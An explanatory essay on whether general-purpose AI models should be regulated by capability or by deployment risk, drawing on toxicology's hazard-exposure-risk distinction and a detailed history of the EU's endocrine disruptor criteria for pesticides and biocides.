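# Regulating general-purpose AI models by capability or by deployment risk, with lessons from chemicals law

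## Hazard, exposure and risk, in chemicals and in AI

A hazard-based rule restricts something because of an inherent property, such as the ability to cause cancer, without estimating how much contact people have with it. A risk-based rule restricts it only where actual or foreseeable use would do too much harm. Chemicals regulators have long argued over which approach to use, notably in the European Union's dispute about endocrine disruptors (substances that harm an organism, its offspring or a population by altering the hormone system). Legislators now face a similar choice with general-purpose AI models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They must decide whether a developer's legal duties should depend on what a model can do, or on who uses it, where, and with what safeguards.

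The terms "hazard", "exposure" and "risk" come from toxicology. People on both sides of the AI debate use them loosely, so applying them to AI requires some care.

### Four words and a fifth

A hazard is the inherent ability of a substance to cause harm. Exposure is how much contact people have with it. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from hazard and exposure combined. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Hazard and risk assessment of chemicals* expresses this as hazard × exposure = risk. The formula is more a mnemonic than a calculation, but it correctly implies that there is no risk if either hazard or exposure is zero. A carcinogen in a sealed drum is a hazard, but it poses no risk while the drum stays sealed. The glossary of *The Second Report on Harmonisation of Risk Assessment Procedures*, from the European Commission's Scientific Steering Committee, ties risk to exposure "under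 defined conditions", so a claim about risk is incomplete if it leaves out the conditions.

Dose is the amount of a substance that a person takes in. Toxicologists usually express it in milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day (mg/kg/day). A substance is more potent if it takes a smaller dose to produce a given effect.

Toxicologists disagree about whether potency is part of hazard or part of risk. Doe, Boobis and colleagues (2021), in *The codification of hazard and its impact*, treat hazard as a combination of potency and the severity of the effect. They cite EU guidance that the dose needed to cause tumours in animals varies up to a billionfold between carcinogens, and they object to any scheme that classes all carcinogens simply as "hazardous". (One of the paper's ten authors works for Syngenta, which makes pesticides.) Slama, Bourguignon and colleagues (2016), in *Scientific Issues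 Relevant to Setting Regulatory Criteria to Identify Endocrine-Disrupting Substances*, argue that potency depends on which adverse effect is considered, and that it matters for safety only in combination with exposure, so it belongs in the estimate of risk. A very weak carcinogen can escape a hazard-based rule if potency counts as part of hazard, but otherwise faces the same restriction as a strong one.

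### How toxicologists assess a chemical

The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assesses human health risks in four steps, which it credits to a 1983 National Academy of Sciences report. The details below follow the EPA's *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment*.

*Hazard identification* means determining whether exposure to the substance can increase the incidence of a specific harm, such as cancer or birth defects, and how good the evidence is. Controlled studies on people would give the best evidence, but most would be unethical. Researchers therefore rely mainly on studies of exposed populations, where records of exposure are poor, and on animal experiments, where they can control the dose but have to guess how closely the animals resemble humans.

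*Dose-response assessment* estimates how much harm different doses of a substance cause. Assessors pick the critical effect, the adverse effect that appears at the lowest dose, on the assumption that preventing it will prevent the others too. They then take the highest dose at which the experiment showed no adverse effect and divide it by uncertainty factors, generally ten for differences between animals and humans and another ten for differences among humans. If that dose is 1 mg/kg/day in rats, dividing by 100 gives a reference dose of 0.01 mg/kg/day. The reference dose is an estimate of the daily exposure that people, including sensitive groups, can probably have over a lifetime without appreciable risk. The EPA puts the uncertainty of such an estimate at perhaps an order of magnitude.

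All this assumes a threshold, a dose below which a substance causes no harm. The EPA assumes no threshold for some substances, including many carcinogens. For these substances, assessors draw a straight line from the lowest reliable data down to zero, then multiply the exposure by the slope of that line to get the added risk of cancer. Under this model, even the smallest dose carries some risk.

*Exposure assessment* measures or estimates how much of the substance reaches people, how often and for how long. Assessors rarely measure exposure directly. They usually infer it from concentrations in air, water or food and from people's daily activities. A factory worker's exposure may differ greatly from that of a weekend visitor to the river downstream, so the EPA looks at a range, with an average case and a high-end case at about the 90th percentile. Assessors also estimate future exposure to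 substances that nobody has released yet, and anyone who has to judge an AI model before launch faces the same task.

In the last step, *risk characterisation*, assessors combine the results of the three earlier steps to judge who is likely to be harmed and how badly, and they state how sure they are. The EPA wants them to keep scientific conclusions separate from policy judgements, including how much risk is too much.

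### Two substances, two rules

An invented example shows how far the two kinds of rule can diverge. Substance A has the reference dose just derived, 0.01 mg/kg/day, and people take in 0.001. Substance B is much less potent, with a reference dose of 1, but it is so widespread that people take in 2. Dividing exposure by reference dose gives the risk quotient, which the EPA's *Risk Assessment for Other Effects* calls the hazard quotient. Suppose also that the law lists substances toxic to reproduction as a hazard class, which includes A but not B.

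| | Substance A | Substance B |
|---|---|---|
| In the listed hazard class? | Yes | No |
| Reference dose (mg/kg/day) | 0.01 | 1 |
| Exposure (mg/kg/day) | 0.001 | 2 |
| Risk quotient | 0.1 | 2 |
| Hazard-based rule | Restricts | Allows |
| Risk-based rule | Allows | Restricts |

The hazard-based rule takes A off the market, even though people take in only a tenth of the amount of it thought safe, and leaves B alone. The risk-based rule takes B off the market and leaves A alone. Supporters of the risk-based rule tend to present the choice this way, which makes their rule look plainly better.

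But the quotient is cruder than the table suggests. It is not a probability, so A's 0.1 does not mean a one-in-ten chance of harm. B's quotient of 2 does not show that B is hurting anyone either. According to *hazard quotient*, an entry in IUPAC's international glossary for chemists, actual harm normally requires a quotient several times greater than 1. A's low quotient also depends on estimates of the reference dose and exposure. If the true reference dose is ten times lower, which is within the EPA's stated uncertainty, A's quotient is 1. If manufacturers find a new use for A and exposure rises twentyfold, the quotient is 2, the same as B's, and the regulator learns of it afterwards.

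Defenders of hazard-based rules account for exposure by presuming it. ChemSec's *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation*, a position paper from an advocacy group that wants stricter law, argues that regulators should presume exposure to the most harmful substances in widely used products, because no one can track a chemical from the factory through the home to the landfill. Under this presumption, regulators will occasionally ban a substance that would have done no harm.

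### When a class ranks evidence

The term "hazard class" can also mislead. The best-known classes, those of the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), rank how sure scientists are that something can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. IARC (2019) combines evidence from people, animals and biological mechanisms. The table gives a typical route into each group, but there are others.

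| Group | Meaning | A typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in humans |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Limited evidence in humans, sufficient in animals |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Limited evidence in humans, less than sufficient in animals |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Evidence too weak for the other groups |

In 2015 IARC put processed meat in Group 1, alongside tobacco smoking and asbestos, and some newspapers concluded that bacon was as bad as cigarettes. The evidence that processed meat causes cancer is about as firm as the evidence for smoking, but smoking is far more dangerous. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of the consumption of red meat and processed meat* (2015) corrected the newspapers' conclusion, reporting that about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide are attributable to diets high in processed meat, against about 1 million to tobacco.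 The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic* compares the risks to an individual. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer about twentyfold, while eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of colorectal cancer by 18 per cent.

The lower end of the scale misleads in the opposite direction, because readers may take Group 3 as a finding of safety, which it is not. Often it means that nobody has done the research. IARC also identifies hazards whose risk appears low in some settings, because exposure may be widespread and nobody has measured it in many populations. IARC does not recommend legislation, so legislators are responsible for any ban that follows from a classification.

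The same confusion can easily arise with AI. Testers may be certain that a model can write a convincing scam email but only suspect that it could help someone make a biological weapon. Ranking these capabilities by strength of evidence would put the scam email first, even though the weapon could do far more harm.

### What a general-purpose AI model is

A developer trains an AI model by running vast amounts of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, the model's parameters or *weights*, until the model's outputs are good. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A general-purpose AI model can competently do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. The same model may draft a contract, repair a program and answer questions about virology, and its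 developer may not have planned for any of these tasks.

*Capability* is what a model can do. Testers use "intrinsic capability" to mean what it can do under skilful testing, regardless of who uses it and what safeguards surround it. *Deployment* is putting the model to use, whether inside the company that made it, in an app, or through an interface that lets other firms' software send requests to the developer's computers. *Safeguards* are measures meant to prevent a capability from being misused. Developers filter questions and answers, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, reserve some functions for customers whose identity they have checked, and train models to refuse certain requests.

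Most of these measures depend on the developer's control of the computers that run the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an *open-weight* model. Whoever downloads them can leave out the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### From chemicals to models

The proposed analogy matches capability to hazard, access and use to exposure, and expected harm to risk. The AI literature already draws similar distinctions under other names. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) separate capability thresholds, levels of ability beyond which a model counts as too risky, from risk thresholds, which state directly how much harm is too much. One example of a risk threshold is a cap on how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals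 cause a given amount of economic damage. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for cyber and biological misuse starting from expected harm, and they account for the conditions of a model's release much as a toxicologist accounts for exposure.

The example of A and B carries over, again with invented numbers. Model A is the stronger: it raises a would-be attacker's chance of success by 10 percentage points. Its developer lets 200 people use it. Model B raises the chance by only half a point, but it is open-weight and a million people have downloaded it. If one user in 100,000 attempts an attack, A's users make 0.002 attempts and B's make 10. Multiplying by the added chance of success gives 0.0002 extra successful attacks for A and 0.05 for B, or 250 times as many. A rule that looks only at capability restricts A. A rule that looks at expected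 harm restricts B. (Both figures measure marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what was possible with tools already available.)

This calculation has the same form as a chemical risk assessment, but its inputs are assumed. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many users will attempt an attack, and the assumption of 200 users would no longer hold if a single copy of A were stolen. AI also lacks an agreed equivalent of the reference dose. Anterola and colleagues observe that the capability thresholds companies have published differ substantially. It is also an open question whether capability is inherent in a model as toxicity is in a molecule.

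### Three decisions inside one question

The question of whether the law should regulate AI models by capability or by deployment combines three decisions: what brings a model under a rule, what its developer must then show, and what restriction follows. The law could base some of these decisions on capability and others on deployment.

Chemicals law already separates hazard, exposure and risk. Under the EU's pesticide rules, as Slama and colleagues describe them, a substance comes under the strict regime if it belongs to a hazard class such as carcinogens. The manufacturer can then try to show that exposure is negligible. If that fails, the regulator refuses approval, and the decision doesn't depend on an estimate of how many cancers the substance would actually cause. People reasonably call this law hazard-based, but exposure still determines whether the exception applies.

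AI companies' own safety policies have a similar structure. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, surveyed these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that most describe dangerous levels of capability and compare test results against them. Reaching such a level does not by itself prevent a model's release. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, distinguishes two thresholds. The "enabling" threshold marks abilities that could permit extreme harm if the developer added no safeguards, while the threshold for acceptable deployment is one the model must meet with its safeguards in place.

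Ebers (2024) argues in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Act abandons its risk-based approach for general-purpose models. The paper was written with support from the technology industry association CCIA Europe. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, although risk also depends on the context of use, the design of the model and the quality of its training. This is a strong criticism of the trigger, but a weaker one of the duties that follow, since the developer must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. Ebers answers that systemic risks are too vague to quantify. That may be so, but this objection concerns the proof the law requires and would apply even if the trigger were perfect.

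The same restriction also need not apply to every release of a model. Suppose tests show that a model can give serious help with a cyberattack, which brings it under a rule. Its developer might satisfy the regulator that filters and identity checks keep the danger low while the model runs on the company's own machines. The same evidence would do very little to justify publishing the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could run the model without the filters or identity checks.

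## The endocrine disruptor dispute in the European Union

On paper, the European Union had chosen to regulate endocrine disruptors by hazard rather than risk before its dispute about them came to a head. It adopted a regulation on pesticides in 2009 and another on biocides (disinfectants, insect repellents and similar products) in 2012. Both forbid regulators to approve an active substance, the ingredient that produces the product's effect, if it disrupts hormones in a way that may harm people. But neither contained a proper test for recognising such a substance. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had until December 2013 to supply one but took until 2018. Most of the argument in between was about what should count as an endocrine disruptor.

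### The cut-off and its exceptions

Regulators call this kind of ban a hazard-based cut-off. Similar bans apply to carcinogens, mutagens (substances that damage genes) and substances toxic to reproduction. Earlier EU law relied on risk assessment for all of these substances. The bans have exceptions.

For pesticides, the main exception is negligible exposure. According to the text reproduced in an annex to a later draft (European Commission, 2016), this means that people use the product in closed systems or other conditions that exclude human contact, and that residues in food stay within a default limit. Article 4(7) separately allows a substance to be approved for five years if farmers have no other way to control a serious danger to plant health.

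The rule for biocides is looser. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 528/2012* (2012) lets regulators approve an endocrine disruptor if the *risk* from exposure is negligible under realistic worst-case conditions, if the substance is essential for countering a serious danger to health or the environment, or if refusing it would harm society out of proportion to the risk. A biocide manufacturer can therefore argue that people take in too little of a substance to suffer harm, whereas a pesticide manufacturer has to show that people hardly come into contact with it.

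Endocrine disruptors are treated so strictly because of the role hormones play in development. *Challenges and solutions in the regulation of chemicals with endocrine disrupting properties*, a 2012 briefing from the campaign groups CHEM Trust and HEAL, explains that hormones guide the growth of the foetus, so a very small amount of a disruptor at a sensitive stage may do permanent damage. Some of that damage, such as a low sperm count, appears only later in life.

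Until the Commission produced its criteria, regulators were to treat a substance as an endocrine disruptor if they suspected it of causing both cancer and reproductive harm. Slama and colleagues point out that this stopgap has no scientific connection with the WHO's definition of an endocrine disruptor. According to *Hormone disrupting pesticides (EDCs)*, a page by PAN Europe, which campaigns against pesticides, the stopgap never led to a pesticide ban.

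### Eighteen editors and their critics

By June 2013 the Commission had draft criteria, and toxicologists were attacking them. Eighteen editors of pharmacology and toxicology journals, Daniel Dietrich and 17 others, signed an editorial that appeared in several of their journals. Dietrich, von Aulock and colleagues (2013), in *Scientifically unfounded precaution drives European Commission's recommendations on EDC regulation*, accused the Commission of almost complete ignorance of the principles of their field. ("EDC" stands for endocrine disrupting chemical.)

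The editors' main argument is that endocrine disruptors are safe below some threshold dose. They describe endocrine disruption as a way a substance acts, which may or may not lead to harm. The hormone system exists to respond to changes in the environment and keep the body in balance, so they argue that it adjusts to small disturbances and that harm begins only when the dose exceeds what the body can compensate for. They wanted regulators to look for this threshold, to take account of "real-life potency", and to rely on harm in whole organisms rather than on effects in isolated test systems.

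The complaint about isolated test systems does not fit the draft well, because the editors themselves quote a passage under which the Commission would have required a demonstrated adverse effect and convincing evidence of a plausible causal link to hormone disruption. They also objected to the draft's presumption that findings in animals apply to people unless data show otherwise, arguing that nobody can prove the absence of an effect. That is logically true, but toxicologists sometimes show that an effect in rats depends on a mechanism that humans lack.

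The argument about thresholds is much more serious. CHEM Trust and HEAL had already given the opposing view in their briefing. Natural hormones are already active in the body, so a chemical that acts alongside them may add to an existing effect without having to cross a threshold of its own. People's natural hormone levels also differ, so a dose that is safe for one person may not be safe for another. And several weak disruptors may together cause harm that none would cause alone.

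The case for the cut-off depends heavily on whether there is a threshold below which exposure is safe. If there is one and toxicologists can find it, an ordinary reference dose would protect people, and the cut-off would ban some products unnecessarily. If there is none, every exposure carries some risk, and the cut-off looks sensible. But a substance can alter hormones and cause harm with or without a threshold, so resolving this question would not establish whether a particular substance is an endocrine disruptor.

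Specialists in endocrine disruption replied quickly. In August 2013, *Science and policy on endocrine disrupters must not be mixed* (Bergman, Andersson and colleagues, 2013), a commentary with 41 authors, called the editorial factually incorrect and said it ignored both the evidence and established principles of risk assessment. Andrea Gore and her co-authors published another reply in *Endocrinology*. According to Slama and colleagues' summary, critics said the editors had misread the draft and overlooked the role of hormones in programming development. Another commentary called on the editors to disclose possible conflicts of interest.

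In October 2013 the Commission brought some of the editors together with endocrine specialists. By Slama and colleagues' account, they agreed on the definition of an endocrine disruptor. They also agreed that some substances have dose-response curves that change direction, and that thresholds for endocrine disruptors are difficult to determine. The last point was a compromise, since a threshold that is hard to find may still exist. Two of Slama's co-authors, Andreas Kortenkamp and Thomas Zoeller, had signed Bergman's reply, so the account comes from one of the two camps. The Commission still missed its deadline two months later, although scientists from both camps had agreed on what the law required it to define.

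### Four options, and the fight over potency

In 2014 the Commission published a "roadmap" with four options and announced that it would assess their economic and social effects before choosing one. The table is based on Slama and colleagues' summary.

| Option | How regulators would identify an endocrine disruptor |
|---|---|
| 1 | No new criteria; the stopgap continues |
| 2 | The WHO definition: a substance either meets it or does not |
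| 3 | The WHO definition, with categories by strength of evidence: endocrine disruptor, suspected endocrine disruptor, endocrine-active substance |
| 4 | The WHO definition, with potency as an additional consideration |

Option 1 would have broken the law, which required criteria. Options 2 and 3 use the same definition but differ over what to do when the evidence is incomplete. Option 4, which caused the dispute, derived from a 2011 paper by British and German authorities. Bourguignon, Slama and colleagues (2016), in *Science-based regulation of endocrine disrupting chemicals in Europe*, report that its stated intention was to reserve the endocrine disruptor label for highly potent substances, taking into account what bans would cost industry. A weak disruptor would then avoid the cut-off and undergo an ordinary risk assessment.

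Slama and colleagues object, among other things, that potency is measured at a single point on a dose-response curve, and somebody has to choose that point. In an invented example, substance C produces a tenth of its maximum effect at 4 mg/kg/day and half of it at 10, while substance D produces a tenth at 1 and half at 30. C is three times as potent as D when measured at half the maximum effect, but D is four times as potent as C when measured at a tenth. There is no toxicological reason to prefer either measuring point. The ranking may also change if a different organ is studied.

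The effect of a hormone-like substance may rise with the dose, peak and then fall, so two different doses can produce the same effect. A laboratory that tests only high doses may see a weak response and wrongly infer that low doses have no effect.

Slama and colleagues also call any potency cutoff arbitrary. If the law set the limit at 10 mg/kg/day, a substance that causes a given harm at 10 would be an endocrine disruptor, but one that causes the same harm at 11 would not. They add that the EU does not use potency to classify carcinogens, which the legislature treats as a comparable danger.

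Bourguignon and colleagues cite diethylstilbestrol and thalidomide as a warning. Doctors prescribed both drugs to pregnant women who showed no ill effects, but the damage appeared in their children, sometimes years later. In some animal tests the drugs had seemed to have negligible potency, but those tests had missed effects on development. Only diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen, is a clear case of hormone disruption. The Slama paper's seven authors all signed Bourguignon's too, so it is not an independent second opinion.

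Some of these arguments are stronger than others. Almost every numerical limit in law is arbitrary, including the line between 10 and 11, and EU experts have drawn such lines before. Doe and colleagues describe how an expert group sorted carcinogens by the dose that gives tumours to a quarter of the test animals. The group counted a carcinogen as highly potent if that dose was below 1 mg/kg/day and as weak if it was above 100. The EU has similar bands for substances toxic to reproduction, with limits at 4 and 400. Regulators use the bands only to decide how much of a substance a mixture may contain, a smaller decision than a ban, but the bands show that officials can choose a measuring point and keep to it.

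Curves that change direction are a bigger problem, because they could make a potency figure taken from high doses badly wrong. How much this matters depends on how many substances have such curves. The scientists who met in October 2013 agreed that these curves exist, but that does not establish how common they are.

Slama and colleagues' best argument is legal. They argue that potency belongs in risk assessment, and that the legislature had chosen a hazard-based rule. Whether to replace it with a risk-based one is "a matter of policy", they write, and anyone who wants that change should amend the law openly instead of bringing risk assessment back "by the back door" through the definition of an endocrine disruptor.

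In 2016 the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, which had co-written the potency proposal five years earlier, held another meeting of scientists from both sides. Bourguignon and colleagues report that the scientists agreed that potency should not be considered when identifying an endocrine disruptor.

### From the missed deadline to the criteria

In July 2014 Sweden sued the Commission for failing to act, a rare kind of case, and other member states supported it. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment in Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2015) went against the Commission on every point. The court held that the biocides regulation had imposed a "clear, precise and unconditional obligation" to adopt criteria by 13 December 2013. The Commission argued that critics had attacked its draft in the summer of 2013 as unscientific and bad for the internal market. The judges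 found this irrelevant because the legislature had already struck a balance between trade and health, and the Commission could not use its delegated powers to reopen it.

The Commission also said that it needed to assess the impact of the options first. The court found no such requirement in the regulation, and added that even a required assessment would not have excused the delay. A few months later, Slama and colleagues also argued that the assessment was unnecessary, since nobody would need one before defining X-rays or explosives. They asked whether, if one definition covered 10 substances and another covered 50 more, the Commission would prefer the second for the sake of health or the first for the sake of industry.

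The comparison with X-rays is somewhat weak, because no law automatically bans whatever scientists classify as an X-ray. When a ban follows automatically from a definition, whoever writes the definition also decides how many products leave the market, and people understandably want to know how many that will be. But the legislature had accepted that consequence when it passed the law, and it had told the Commission to base the criteria on science.

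According to EUbusiness, the Commission presented two drafts on 15 June 2016, one for biocides and one for pesticides. Both used the WHO definition and left out potency, so the endocrine specialists had won the main argument of the previous three years. But the pesticide draft also changed the exception. PAN Europe reports that "negligible exposure" was to become "negligible risk", which would have allowed residues of endocrine disruptors in food up to the usual limits for other pesticides. The European Commission (2016) supported the change by citing the scientific opinion of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the EU.

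Both sides could cite EFSA's 2013 *Scientific Opinion on the hazard assessment of endocrine disruptors*. It defines an endocrine disruptor by an adverse effect, an endocrine activity and a plausible causal relationship between them, much as Slama and colleagues wanted. It also concludes that regulators can assess the risk of endocrine disruptors as they do for most other substances, as Dietrich and the other editors wanted. These positions are consistent because they answer different questions. The definition establishes which substances are endocrine disruptors, while the legislature decides whether regulators should ban those substances outright or estimate their risk. In a note added to their paper in proof, Slama and colleagues protested that the Commission was now proposing to abandon the hazard-based approach.

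*Disrupted Criteria*, a report by the environmental law group ClientEarth, counts four versions of the draft criteria from June 2016 onwards. Member states agreed on a pesticide text on 4 July 2017, and the Commission adopted matching criteria for biocides on 4 September, according to Research Professional News. The European Parliament then rejected the pesticide text by 456 votes to 115, with 60 abstentions, according to Parltrack. Parliament held that the Commission had no power to add the text's exemption for pesticides designed to attack the hormone systems of pests.

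The Commission dropped the exemption, and in April 2018 it adopted *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/605* (2018). The regulation treats a pesticide as an endocrine disruptor for humans if it harms an intact organism or its offspring by altering the function of the hormone system. Assessors must weigh all the relevant evidence, including studies that found no effect, but they need only a biologically plausible link between the hormonal change and the harm. A substance does not meet the definition if there is evidence that the effect does not occur in humans. The criteria have applied since November 2018, and the exception for negligible exposure did not change.

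The regulation sets no potency limit, but assessors still have to consider dose. Almost any substance will upset an animal's hormones if the dose is high enough to make the animal ill, so assessors must disregard harm that is merely a by-product of general poisoning. They must also consider the "limit dose", the highest dose that testing guidelines call for. PAN Europe complains that these rules bring potency back into the assessment. It says EFSA dismissed hormonal effects of four pesticides, including the weedkiller 2,4-D, because the effects appeared only at doses above those that caused other damage. The complaint is partly fair. A high dose is a reason to suspect general poisoning but does not prove it, and an assessor who relies on dose alone has in effect applied a potency limit. However, Slama and colleagues had themselves welcomed the by-product rule as a way to exclude very high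 doses without bringing in potency.

In 2023 the EU adopted something close to option 3 by another route, when it added endocrine disruptors to the hazard classes in its general law on classifying and labelling chemicals. Category 1 covers known and presumed disruptors, and category 2 covers suspected ones. Williams (2026), a Commission official, notes in the presentation *Regulation 1107/2009* that category 1 corresponds very closely to the disruptors that regulators already identify under the pesticides regulation. The cut-off therefore still does not apply to suspected disruptors. The Commission and member states are still discussing how to align the two laws. Williams calls alignment a step back for persistent and mobile chemicals, another of the new classes, because existing methods estimate the risk more realistically.

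### What the criteria have done

The EU first refused to approve pesticides for being endocrine disruptors in November 2023, fourteen years after it adopted the pesticides regulation and five years after the criteria took effect. PAN Europe lists ten pesticides that the EU had refused on these grounds by the autumn of 2026 and eight more that EFSA has identified as endocrine disruptors but regulators have yet to ban, for a total of at least eighteen.

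The number of refusals slightly overstates what the criteria achieved. One of the ten substances, asulam-sodium, never had EU approval. Another, dimethomorph, had been officially classified as toxic to reproduction since 2019 and should have lost its approval under a different cut-off more than four years before it did.

PAN Europe's list covers only pesticides. For biocides, even the basic review of substances already in use is late. The Council of the EU notes that this review began in 2000 and should have ended in 2010. It now runs until the end of 2030.

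The EU normally approves a pesticide for a fixed period, and the cut-off takes effect when the approval comes up for renewal. If the assessment is late, the Commission extends the approval and the product stays on sale. The table compares the year when some of these approvals should have ended with the date of refusal. The dates come from PAN Europe's list and its *EU Member States obstruct ban on harmful Endocrine-Disrupting Pesticides*.

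| Substance | Approval originally due to end | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Metiram | 2016 | November 2023 |
| Dimethomorph | 2017 | May 2024 |
| Benthiavalicarb | 2018 | November 2023 |
| Clofentezine | 2018 | November 2023 |
| Triflusulfuron-methyl | 2019 | November 2023 |
| Buprofezin | 2021 | September 2026 |
| Cyprodinil | 2017 | Not yet |
| Fludioxonil | 2018 | Not yet |
| Fenoxaprop-P-ethyl | 2018 | Not yet |

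A refusal doesn't take a product off the market immediately either, because manufacturers and farmers have usually had another 18 months to sell and use up their stocks. For example, member states agreed in March 2025 to ban the weedkiller flufenacet, and the ban takes effect in December 2026.

PAN Europe blames the chemical industry for most of the delay, but its own account also points to missing test data. When the criteria took effect, many of the pesticides had not undergone the necessary tests, so EFSA paused its assessments and asked the manufacturers for data. According to PAN Europe, the pause for the fungicide boscalid lasted from August 2019 to January 2025, and regulators asked for more data in October 2025. Companies have also invoked the exception for negligible exposure, which PAN Europe says causes delay but has never saved a product. Regulators have not finished deciding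 what the exception means. In May 2026 Williams told colleagues that the Commission would "soon" begin the procedure for adopting guidance on it.

Since 2024 the main obstacle has been political. That year EFSA concluded that fludioxonil, a fungicide used across the EU on fruit, vegetables and cereals, is an endocrine disruptor. By the middle of 2025, PAN Europe reports, nine member states were resisting a ban and asking for a renewal under Article 4(7), arguing that farmers have no alternative. The Commission had acknowledged that the article did not allow this, but it did not propose a ban. PAN Europe's *More delay in EU's protection against hazardous pesticides* (2026) describes a standstill of more than a year in the committee where member states vote on pesticides, which ended with the ban on buprofezin in September 2026. The Commission has since proposed more bans, including some on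 endocrine disruptors, but member states had still not decided on them in early December, according to PAN Europe's *A call for a ban of 12 harmful pesticides without further delay* (2026).

Campaigners have begun to bypass the committee. The EU approves active substances, but national authorities authorise the products that contain them. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that these authorities must take the latest science into account, and PAN Europe has won a case against Pitcher, a product that contains fludioxonil. PAN Europe's *PAN Netherlands calls for the withdrawal of 50 endocrine disrupting pesticide products* (2026) reports that the group's Dutch member then asked the national authority to withdraw 50 more products. If such requests succeed, one country may take products off the market because of a hazard finding while the EU as a whole is still deciding.

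The Commission published a review of its experience with the criteria in November 2025, and on 16 December it proposed a package to simplify food safety legislation. According to Williams, many approvals would no longer expire under the package. Approvals would still expire for some substances, including those with problematic hazards, those approved under Article 4(7), and those whose risk assessments leave important uncertainties. About 200 renewals already under way would continue, and regulators would have to select substances periodically for review. Farmers with no reasonable alternative to a banned product could have three years to use it up, instead of 18 months.

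For endocrine disruptors, the end of automatic expiry matters most. Until now, old pesticides have been assessed against the new criteria when their approvals came up for renewal. Without an expiry date, someone has to decide to reopen the file, and the record so far suggests that this could be slow. PAN Europe's *EU Member States back weakening of pesticide safety* (2026) reports that member states endorsed a compromise version on 30 September 2026. Maurin's *EU-Pläne zu Pestizidzulassung* (2026) reports that in late November medical societies were warning that unlimited approvals would have serious consequences for health.

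### Would finer classes have ended the quarrel?

Doe and colleagues think the whole dispute rests on a mistake, because the trouble comes from yes-or-no classes and has little to do with hazard and risk. They describe three ways of recording a hazard. Level 1 sorts chemicals into hazardous and not hazardous. Level 2 puts them into several bands by potency and severity, as the EU does with skin irritants. Level 3 gives each chemical its own safe dose. The EU's test for endocrine disruptors is at Level 1, and a "yes" leads to a ban, so each side collects evidence to support the answer it wants.

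Slama and colleagues also wanted more than two classes. They favored Option 3, which grades chemicals by the strength of the evidence, as IARC does with carcinogens. This would not satisfy Doe and colleagues, who consider such schemes effectively Level 1. Their criticism is reasonable, but grading by evidence warns manufacturers and the public about suspected disruptors, and it lets regulators move a substance up or down as studies come in.

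Doe and colleagues are surely right that people fight harder over a single yes-or-no answer when a ban depends on it. But they wrote in 2021, before the first refusals, and events since then count against the rest of their claim. The governments that oppose a ban on fludioxonil argue that farmers need it, and better potency bands would not change that. The earlier proposal, in 2016, to replace "negligible exposure" with "negligible risk" concerned what should happen after classification, and it would have been just as contentious with five classes as with two. Doe and colleagues could reply that potency bands would have given the weaker disruptors milder restrictions, and so fewer people a reason to fight. That may be true, but somebody would still have had to decide which bands lead to a ban, and the EU was already quarrelling over that decision.

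Member states disagreed about the cut-off for endocrine disruptors before the pesticides regulation became law. According to CHEM Trust and HEAL, Britain, Romania and Ireland abstained when member states agreed on the text in June 2008, and Britain formally declared its concerns about the cut-off. The cut-off was adopted, but three years later British and German officials proposed a potency limit that would have exempted many pesticides from it. By then the law had fixed what would happen to an endocrine disruptor, so only the definition could still be adjusted. People who wanted fewer bans argued for a narrower definition, while people who wanted the law applied in full defended a broader one, and both gave scientific reasons.

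Some of those reasons were good, and the disagreement about thresholds was real. But the dispute went on for years even after the scientists agreed on the definition in October 2013, because it was about how many useful products the EU should give up to avoid a harm of unknown size. Toxicologists can only inform that choice. The December 2025 package at least puts part of it before the legislature, where Slama and colleagues had said it belonged. Ministers and members of Parliament can vote on longer approvals without anyone having to redefine an endocrine disruptor.

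## Whether capability is intrinsic to a model, and how it is measured

A hazard-based rule needs a property that is intrinsic to the thing it regulates and that a laboratory can test for. Toxicologists argue about how to measure toxicity, but they accept that two pure samples of the same substance are equally toxic. An AI model's capability is harder to establish, because the same model can fail a test and then pass it when the testers reword the question or give it a calculator.

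### What testers add

*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers may rephrase the question, let the model write out its reasoning, or give it tools such as a web browser. They may build *scaffolding*, which is software that calls the model repeatedly, stores the model's notes and passes its output to the tools. They may also fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) or let it compute for longer before it answers.

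Even simple changes to how a model is tested affect its score. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) note in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* that the best results on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, mostly come from elaborate set-ups. For instance, testers may show the model 32 worked examples and keep the best of eight answers.

Fine-tuning can do much more. The company EvolutionaryScale published scores for ESM3, its family of protein-design models, before and after fine-tuning. Each task was to design a protein that holds certain building blocks in exact positions around another molecule. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved within 128 attempts (Hayes, 2025, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*).

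| Size of model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 15% | 19% |
| 7 billion parameters | 19% | 37% |
| 98 billion parameters | 27% | 66% |

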